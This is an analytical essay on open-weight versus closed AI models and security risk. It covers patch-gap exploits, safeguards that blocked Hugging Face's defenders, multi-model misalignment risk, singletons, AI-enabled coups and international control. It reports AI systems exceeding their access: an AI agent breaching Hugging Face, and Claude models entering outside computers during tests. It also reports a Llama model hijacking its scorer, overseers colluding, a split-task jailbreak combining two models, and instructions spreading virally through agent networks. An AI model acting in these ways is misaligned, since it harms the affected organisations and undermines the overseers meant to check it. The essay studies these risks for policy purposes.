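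Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August, about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues treat the release as the end of defenders' head start, though GLM-5.3 still performed well below Fable 5, which had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, on the exploit tests. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the finding agrees with the government tests of other Chinese models.

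Mozilla may be an unusually favourable case, because it has a specialist security team, controls its own code and can update most users' browsers automatically. The total of 10,000 is the number of flaws defenders found, but a flaw is harmless only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Hospitals and factories can take a long time to install fixes.

### Z.ai's delay

Z.ai gave defenders some extra time by holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. It used the delay to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and let selected security partners use the model under controlled conditions. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers. Z.ai said its models had by then found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were critical or high in severity. The company acknowledged that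 it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before they can use the models best at hacking. The delay gave defenders about a tenth more time after Mythos Preview. Two weeks is too short for most maintainers to work through a long list of flaws, and Z.ai spent part of it on safeguards, which do not last in open weights. The delay still matters as a precedent because a company whose business depends on publishing weights accepted that defenders should have a powerful model first. It could wait longer next time without losing much if its rivals did the same.

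### When a repair helps the attacker

Fixing a flaw can also reveal it. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users, a delay security engineers call the patch gap. An attacker who studies a change during that time may be able to work out what was wrong. The gap used to be fairly safe because few people had the skill to exploit it quickly.

Anthropic had already found that Mythos Preview could turn security fixes into working exploits. It built exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and eight full attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. At that point, only a closed model was known to do this so well.

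By October an open-weight model could also turn patches into working attacks. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public information available when that version came out. Without further help, the model built a working attack on all six releases they tried, for about $1,000 each. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), these were all the releases current between 17 September and 26 October, so each was current for about a week on average. The model needed 12 to 48 hours, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), so a real attacker would usually have had several days left before the next release.

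Epoch AI warned Mozilla, which fixed the vulnerability in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of attempts, so the result does not apply to all software. A better model might still succeed against Chrome.

Few organisations had used the preparation window better than Mozilla, but finding and fixing old flaws was not enough, and its browser was still open to attack in the autumn. Attackers can study a published fix and exploit the flaw in the short time before users receive the update. The more flaws AI helps maintainers repair, the more fixes attackers can study. Epoch advises developers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and to avoid publishing together several fixes that an attacker could combine. A company can make these changes to its release process in a few months, but it must make them in addition to fixing the flaws that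 Mythos Preview finds.

### Defenders who need open weights

Supporters of open weights object that defenders need these models as much as attackers do, and they gained a strong example in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the stolen passwords in the log didn't have to leave its systems, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

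The models that refused turned out to be Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and the intruder turned out to be a combination of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one not yet released (Fortune (2026)). *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter to readers of deeplearning.ai, described this as reversing the story that open models are the danger and closed models are the defence.

The case shows that safeguards can lock out honest defenders when they most need access. OpenAI's unreleased model also harmed an outside company before any open-weight model could have done the same. This contradicts the assumption behind the preparation window that a dangerous ability does no harm while only a closed lab has it.

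But Hugging Face's experience is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of the most capable models. The company needed a competent model that wouldn't refuse to read a log, and GLM-5.2 was well behind the frontier. A closed lab could have met the same need by giving Hugging Face access to a version with fewer safeguards, but the lab would have had to approve it before the attack, and Hugging Face would still have had to send its data outside the company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

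Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further and argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. The Next Web reported that he thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face could put a new model to work over a few days, while a hospital is more like the maintainers in the first row of the table above, who still have most of their flaws to fix when open-weight models catch up.

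### Lambert's second thoughts

Lambert had long thought that fears about open weights and hacking were exaggerated. In the early autumn he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. By then GLM-5.3, which he considered to be at the same level, had been public for more than a month, and he saw little sign of harm. He argued that people who warned of disaster had in effect made a prediction that was failing.

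A run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some called Black October. On 30 October, Lambert returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe. He also stressed that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, someone using Epoch's Firefox result would still have to get people to visit a page containing the exploit.

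Lambert's observation of a quiet September is weak evidence about what would have happened in April, because defenders had worked with Mythos Preview for almost five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. If little went wrong, the danger may have been exaggerated or the repairs may have prevented the harm, and we can't tell which from this observation. It also covered only a few weeks, and criminals need time to adopt a new tool.

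The October disclosures are just as hard to interpret. Each means that somebody, often a defender using an AI model, found a serious flaw. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that emergency responders were overstretched and thinks this looks like the system working. A better test would compare the damage from attacks before and after GLM-5.3, both for organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview and for similar ones that did not. Until someone does that, the main evidence that the window prevented harm is the flaws that defenders fixed. Those fixes are good evidence that defenders used the time, but they do not show how many attacks were avoided.

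### Biology

A window of the same length probably helps defenders less in biology, because they can't protect people as quickly as they can patch software. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. The Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations in late 2020, and much of the world waited longer for a dose. Preparing for a weapon that an AI model might help to make is harder still, because defenders don't know in advance which pathogen it would use.

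Defences that work against many diseases are a better use of the time. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders and customers for signs of danger, and governments can stockpile protective equipment and improve the air in public buildings. Introducing stricter checks on DNA orders might take months if the rules were already written. Most of the other measures take years, so even ten months would only be enough time to start them.

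Defenders also get less warning of biological threats than of hacking. Testers can check directly whether a hacking attack works, but they cannot safely try out a biological weapon. They rely instead on questions, partial tasks and supervised laboratory work, so they may not recognise a dangerous ability when it first appears in a closed model. Defenders would then start preparing late, with less time left before open-weight models catch up.

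The case for keeping dangerous abilities out of open-weight models altogether is stronger in biology than in hacking, because a defence takes so long. *Deep Ignorance* did this by filtering dangerous material from the training data, which may also be more practical in biology. A developer would have to decide to filter before training, and no government review requires it to. In the summer of 2026, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly covered only closed models, which it reviewed for cyber risk.

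## Safety in a world with many top models

If open-weight developers catch up, or several labs stay level with one another, no single company's model will shape events. The second or third premise of the lead argument will then be false, and safety will depend on a population of strong models, some better aligned than others. According to Fogelson and colleagues, how a catastrophe would come about determines whether the population's average alignment matters most, or its best-aligned member, or its worst.

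If a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe that no other system could prevent, safety would depend most on the least careful developer. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, after very little testing, the weights of a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures are still voluntary.

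If one trustworthy system would be enough to keep the world safe, for instance by designing defences that everyone can use, the best-aligned model matters most. Each extra developer then adds another chance of producing a well-aligned model. If each had an independent 30% chance, five developers would have an 83% chance of producing at least one. The average alignment of all the models matters if aligned systems can combine against misaligned ones, and in that case spreading strong models widely could make the world safer.

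### Two cases with opposite results

Suppose that each top system has an independent 2% chance of being badly misaligned, and that one such system is enough for a catastrophe. With *n* systems, the risk is 1 − 0.98^*n*, which is about 10% for five systems and 64% for fifty. To bring the risk from fifty systems down to 10%, developers would have to cut each system's chance of misalignment to about 0.2%. The number of systems could also far exceed the number of developers, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model and each altered copy may fail in its own way.

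Now suppose that aligned systems can jointly contain a misaligned one. The outcome then depends on how much computing power each side has and on whether attack or defence is easier. Let *m* be the misaligned systems' share of all computing power, *d* the fraction of the aligned systems' computing power that goes into defence, and *k* the amount of defensive computing needed to stop one unit of attack. If the misaligned systems put everything into attacking, the defenders hold out as long as

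*d*(1 − *m*) > *km*, or *m* < *d* / (*d* + *k*).

The table shows the largest misaligned share that the defenders can contain.

| Defensive computing needed per unit of attack (*k*) | All aligned computing on defence | 10% on defence | 1% on defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

With fifty equally large systems, each has 2% of the computing power. If *k* is 1 and the aligned systems use 10% of their computing power for defence, they can contain four misaligned systems but not five. The chance that five or more of the fifty are misaligned is 0.3%. With five systems, each has 20% of the computing power, so even one misaligned system is too large to contain, and the risk is 10%. Going from five systems to fifty therefore cuts the risk about thirtyfold, whereas in the first case the same change raised it more than sixfold.

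If attack becomes ten times as easy, the defenders can contain only 1% of the computing power. One misaligned system out of fifty is then again more than they can contain, and the risk returns to 64%. So people who disagree about whether the average or the worst model matters may actually disagree about *k* and *d*. Nobody has measured *k*, and it surely differs between fields. It is probably much higher in biology than in software, since vaccines take far longer to develop than patches. Computing power is also a crude measure of strength, because it leaves out the attacker's advantage of surprise and the defenders' police, courts and control of the electricity supply.

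### Systems that fail together

Both calculations assume that the systems fail independently. The table compares this with a case where half of each system's 2% risk comes from a fault that all fifty share, such as a flaw in a common training method, and a case where all of the risk is shared.

| Source of each system's 2% risk | Risk if one misaligned system is enough | Risk if defenders can contain up to four |
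|---|---|---|
| Entirely its own | 64% | 0.3% |
| Half its own, half shared | 40% | 1.0% |
| Entirely shared | 2% | 2% |

When systems share faults, their failures tend to coincide. This lowers the risk if one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, because at least one failure is less likely than if the faults were independent. It raises the risk if aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, because a shared fault may leave no aligned system to do so. If the whole risk is shared, fifty systems carry the same risk as one.

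Real models have a lot in common. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect correlated failures because a small number of underlying models power many AI agents. Developers also train those models on much of the same data, some of it written by other models. Distillation may also pass one teacher model's faults to several developers' models. Counting companies can therefore overstate the number of independent chances. Still, developers' choices make a difference. Pass rates varied widely in the comparison of 24 models described earlier, so the models do not share all their faults.

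Faults can also spread after release. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with networks of up to a million AI agents, in which one malicious image set off instructions that the agents passed to one another in routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, reaching a million would take about 20 steps.

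Labs hope to use some AI systems to oversee others, but correlated failures would weaken that defence too. An overseer trained in the same way as the system it checks may miss the same problems, or the two may collude. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of language models that collude in simulated markets, cites findings that even overseers can collude with each other, although each system follows its own rules.

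Hammond and colleagues also tested whether a model would attack its overseer. They trained a small Llama model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another model would score the reviews, and never when told that people would. It had learned the idea in training, so the experiment shows only that such behaviour can appear without a direct instruction. The remedies they suggest include using a wider variety of models and introducing updates gradually.

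### The case for one dominant power

If many systems can fail together or fight one another, one remedy is to put a single power in charge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A good singleton could solve problems that independent powers may not be able to, such as arms races. Bostrom adds that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could create a singleton by using its technology to stop others from catching up, which is the strongest sense in which the leaders' models could dominate.

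Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a further reason to consider strong central power. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

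An open-weight model that let anyone make a pandemic virus would fit this description. Deterrence would not work on everyone, and if more than one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be thousands of such people worldwide. Bostrom thinks that protecting against most such dangers would require extremely effective preventive policing, strong global governance, or both. To show how far policing might have to go, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

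He does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and offers no overall judgement on surveillance or world government. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), he also warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Bostrom himself states the serious objection that under a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". When a country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and better-run countries can serve as examples. None of this would help under a bad singleton, which might also be permanent.

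### Who would control the winner

A single dominant AI system could be well aligned, in the sense of doing what its owners ask, and still be dangerous because of what they ask. Tom Davidson and colleagues focus on this danger in *AI-enabled coups*. Anyone seizing power by force has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this check. A small group in a company or government that controlled the only such systems might then take over a country.

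This is the main objection to wanting one winner, and it shows that the lead argument is ambiguous. A model that helped its developer's chief executive overthrow a government would not count as aligned here, because the intention would not be legitimate. But tests of whether a model follows instructions would not reveal the problem. A developer could even train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and outsiders would need a way to detect that.

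The dangers from people and from misaligned AI can also compound each other. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power themselves. The plotter would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to control it.

Having several top developers makes a coup harder if it requires exclusive access to the best AI, because opponents can use a comparable system to resist. If any one top system is enough, having more developers may not help, since each is another possible source of a coup. Power can also become concentrated without a coup. Fogelson and colleagues expect that if a better model is always worth having, the owners of the most computing power will dictate the terms on which others use AI. These owners could restrict harmful uses,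 but also uses that only threaten their profits.

### Defence without a dominant power

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to avoid a dominant power by making attacks less effective. In an interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), he called this defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as better vaccines and stronger infrastructure. The aim is to lower *k* in the containment formula.

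Buterin applied the idea to superintelligence in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was answering a scenario in which one American company's misaligned AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. If the world's strongest AI could cover the land with factories by then, he argued, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters against disease. He preferred to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves, because a powerful AI could use a worldwide enforcement system for its own ends. He also wanted people to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them, which requires models whose weights they can obtain.

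Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He shared the worry about relying on a single dominant AI and agreed that hostility to open source could become riskier. But he thought some threats have to be stopped at their source, just as societies catch murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour. With superintelligence, he argued, the most powerful AI systems at any time have to be aligned, while misalignment in weaker ones may be tolerable.

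Kokotajlo also doubted that aligned systems would be close enough behind to help. He feared that a misaligned AI with a six-month lead during very fast progress would find a strategy its rivals had missed or sabotage their defences. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, at least one would need an aligned model, and he expected the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months.

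Davidson disagreed in the same discussion, arguing that an AI that wanted to take over by force would need factories and other physical infrastructure. These take years to build, so a rival six months behind would still have time to respond. On this view, one lab that solved alignment could protect the world even if the others failed, which Davidson saw as a reason not to merge AI development into a single project. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how long a takeover would take. Having several competing developers is an advantage if a takeover needs years of visible construction, but may not be if it could happen in a few months, mostly through software and persuasion.

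Defence also depends on someone building it in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asked why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions brought on by chatbots. The researcher Abram Demski pointed out that the best AI systems in the scenario are all allied, so they could quietly fail to produce the defences that would stop them. Davidson suggested that human experts independently list the most promising defences and check whether the AI left any out. Kokotajlo replied that the people who became suspicious would probably not persuade everyone else. Similarly, OpenAI does not pursue many plausible reforms that would limit its own power, and few people treat this as proof of bad intent.

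### Harm when every system obeys its owner

AI systems perfectly aligned with their owners would still be dangerous if the owners had conflicting goals. Suppose two hostile countries let AI systems manage their air defences, and each system does what its commanders want. Each country shortens its response time because the other might strike first, until a person would have no time to intervene. After a false alarm, the two aligned systems start a war that neither country wanted.

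Hammond and colleagues build on a general point Andrew Critch and David Krueger made in 2020. They argue that capable, aligned agents can produce disastrous outcomes even when their goals are very similar. Errors that are tolerable in one system can also add up when many systems interact. In one of their experiments, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

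Combining models can also create a danger that none of them has alone. Hammond and colleagues describe an attack in which an attacker gives the difficult but harmless-looking steps of a task to a strong model with strict safeguards, and the openly harmful steps to a weaker model without them. When asked for vulnerable code, Claude 3 Opus and an altered open-weight Llama model each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. Testing a closed lab's safeguarded model and a much weaker open-weight model separately can therefore miss harm that the two make possible together.

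Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower failure in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People influence economies and governments partly because those institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute, companies and states that rely on it will tend to outcompete those that rely on people, and people will gradually lose influence. This can happen without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough, even if each decision to hand over another task is sensible for whoever makes it.

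The argument assumes that people could not coordinate to stop the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment or political unrest might interrupt that progress and give people a chance to regain influence, but they would need to act while governments still depended on them.

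Competition makes gradual disempowerment harder to prevent, because a country that kept people in charge of decisions might fall behind one that did not. A singleton could remove this competitive pressure by imposing a common rule on everyone, but if it no longer needed its citizens' work, it would have little reason to listen to them. Hammond and colleagues recommend more research on getting AI systems to cooperate on their owners' behalf. They are fairly optimistic that this could help, since truly zero-sum conflicts seem rare, though it would help less where the owners want incompatible things.

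### Whether aligned leaders could police the rest

Kokotajlo's view that only the strongest systems have to be aligned suggests a fallback for the lead argument. Even if many developers have strong models, the strongest models, if aligned, might keep misaligned ones in check. This would require tracking advanced chips and inspecting data centres at home and abroad to find where the misaligned models were running. For open-weight models, it would also require monitoring what people did on their own machines. Stopping a dangerous system would require the power to cut its electricity, seize its hardware or break into it over a network.

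No AI company has these powers or a legal right to take them. When Claude models entered outside organisations' computers during tests, Anthropic treated it as misconduct. A policing system would have to break into computers deliberately, and a model trained to stay within its authority should refuse unless someone entitled to approve the action had done so. The US government can authorise action against American companies and sometimes abroad, but China would probably regard an attack on a Chinese data centre as a hostile act. China could also claim the right to police American labs. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force is costly and risky when other powers are strong enough to resist.

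Agreement between governments would be a better source of authority. Kokotajlo wants international regulation of the most advanced AI and compares it to the UN Security Council, which he considers much less dangerous than rule by one company's AI. Another participant in that discussion objected that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, later worked out a version in *AI 2040* (2026). In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, joint regulation would let each country take time over safety without fearing that the other was cutting corners. The plan would also make research radically transparent and spread the benefits of AI widely, according to *AI 2027's author returns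 with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo. The plan therefore restrains the strongest systems without relying on one company's lead.

Such an agreement has drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full draft treaty, concedes that its plan would mean giving up the American technological lead. Inspections could also leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The paper argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting because a race to superintelligence would be even more dangerous.

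A lead of a few months leaves very little time to arrange any of this, and the closest precedent is discouraging. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and many of the scientists who built them wanted international control. Bostrom recounts that their views had little influence, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A superintelligent system might give its owner a more decisive advantage than a few early bombs did, but open-weight developers are only three to ten months behind, and some closed rivals are closer.

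The enforcing system would also have to be much more capable than its rivals, because a police force has to win almost every time. If the pattern that Jones found in the board game Hex held here, a leader four months ahead would win about 70% of its contests and have less than a 3% chance of winning ten in a row. Several aligned systems working together might do much better, and AI that speeds up research could make a lead of a few months worth far more than it is now. But faster research would also leave governments less time to decide what to authorise, and labs less time to check that the enforcing system was aligned. A misaligned enforcing system would already hold the powers needed for a takeover.

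### Restricting open weights without losing sight of them

Governments could make policing easier by limiting how many people have strong models. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights may reduce authorities' oversight more than it reduces the danger. People who lose a legal way to use a model may turn to informal copies, foreign providers or smuggled chips, where nobody checks what they do. Countries that cannot train their own models would also become more dependent on a few foreign companies.

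For example, suppose 100 groups use a strong open-weight model, 40 through hosting companies that look for misuse and 60 on their own machines. A ban persuades half of the groups to stop, but the remaining 50 all work unmonitored. The number of unmonitored users has then fallen by only a sixth, from 60 to 50. If the groups that stopped were mostly law-abiding companies, the danger may hardly have changed.

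Gomes offers indirect evidence. American prosecutors uncovered a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. These findings show that people evade restrictions, but they don't measure how many obey them. The survey also covered public AI tools in general, many of which are closed.

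The argument is stronger against a ban on using published models than against an agreement not to publish new ones. If nobody releases or steals a model's weights, an informal market cannot supply them. But such an agreement would have to include every capable developer, and a ban in one country would leave copies available elsewhere.

Gomes proposes keeping weights open and putting controls in the hardware, for instance chips that let an inspector verify what they are running. Governments could then look for dangerous training or use without deciding who may download a model. Gomes acknowledges that older chips, the difficulty of checking at scale and the protection of civil liberties would be problems. Whoever received the chips' reports would also gain some of the surveillance power that makes a single dominant authority dangerous.
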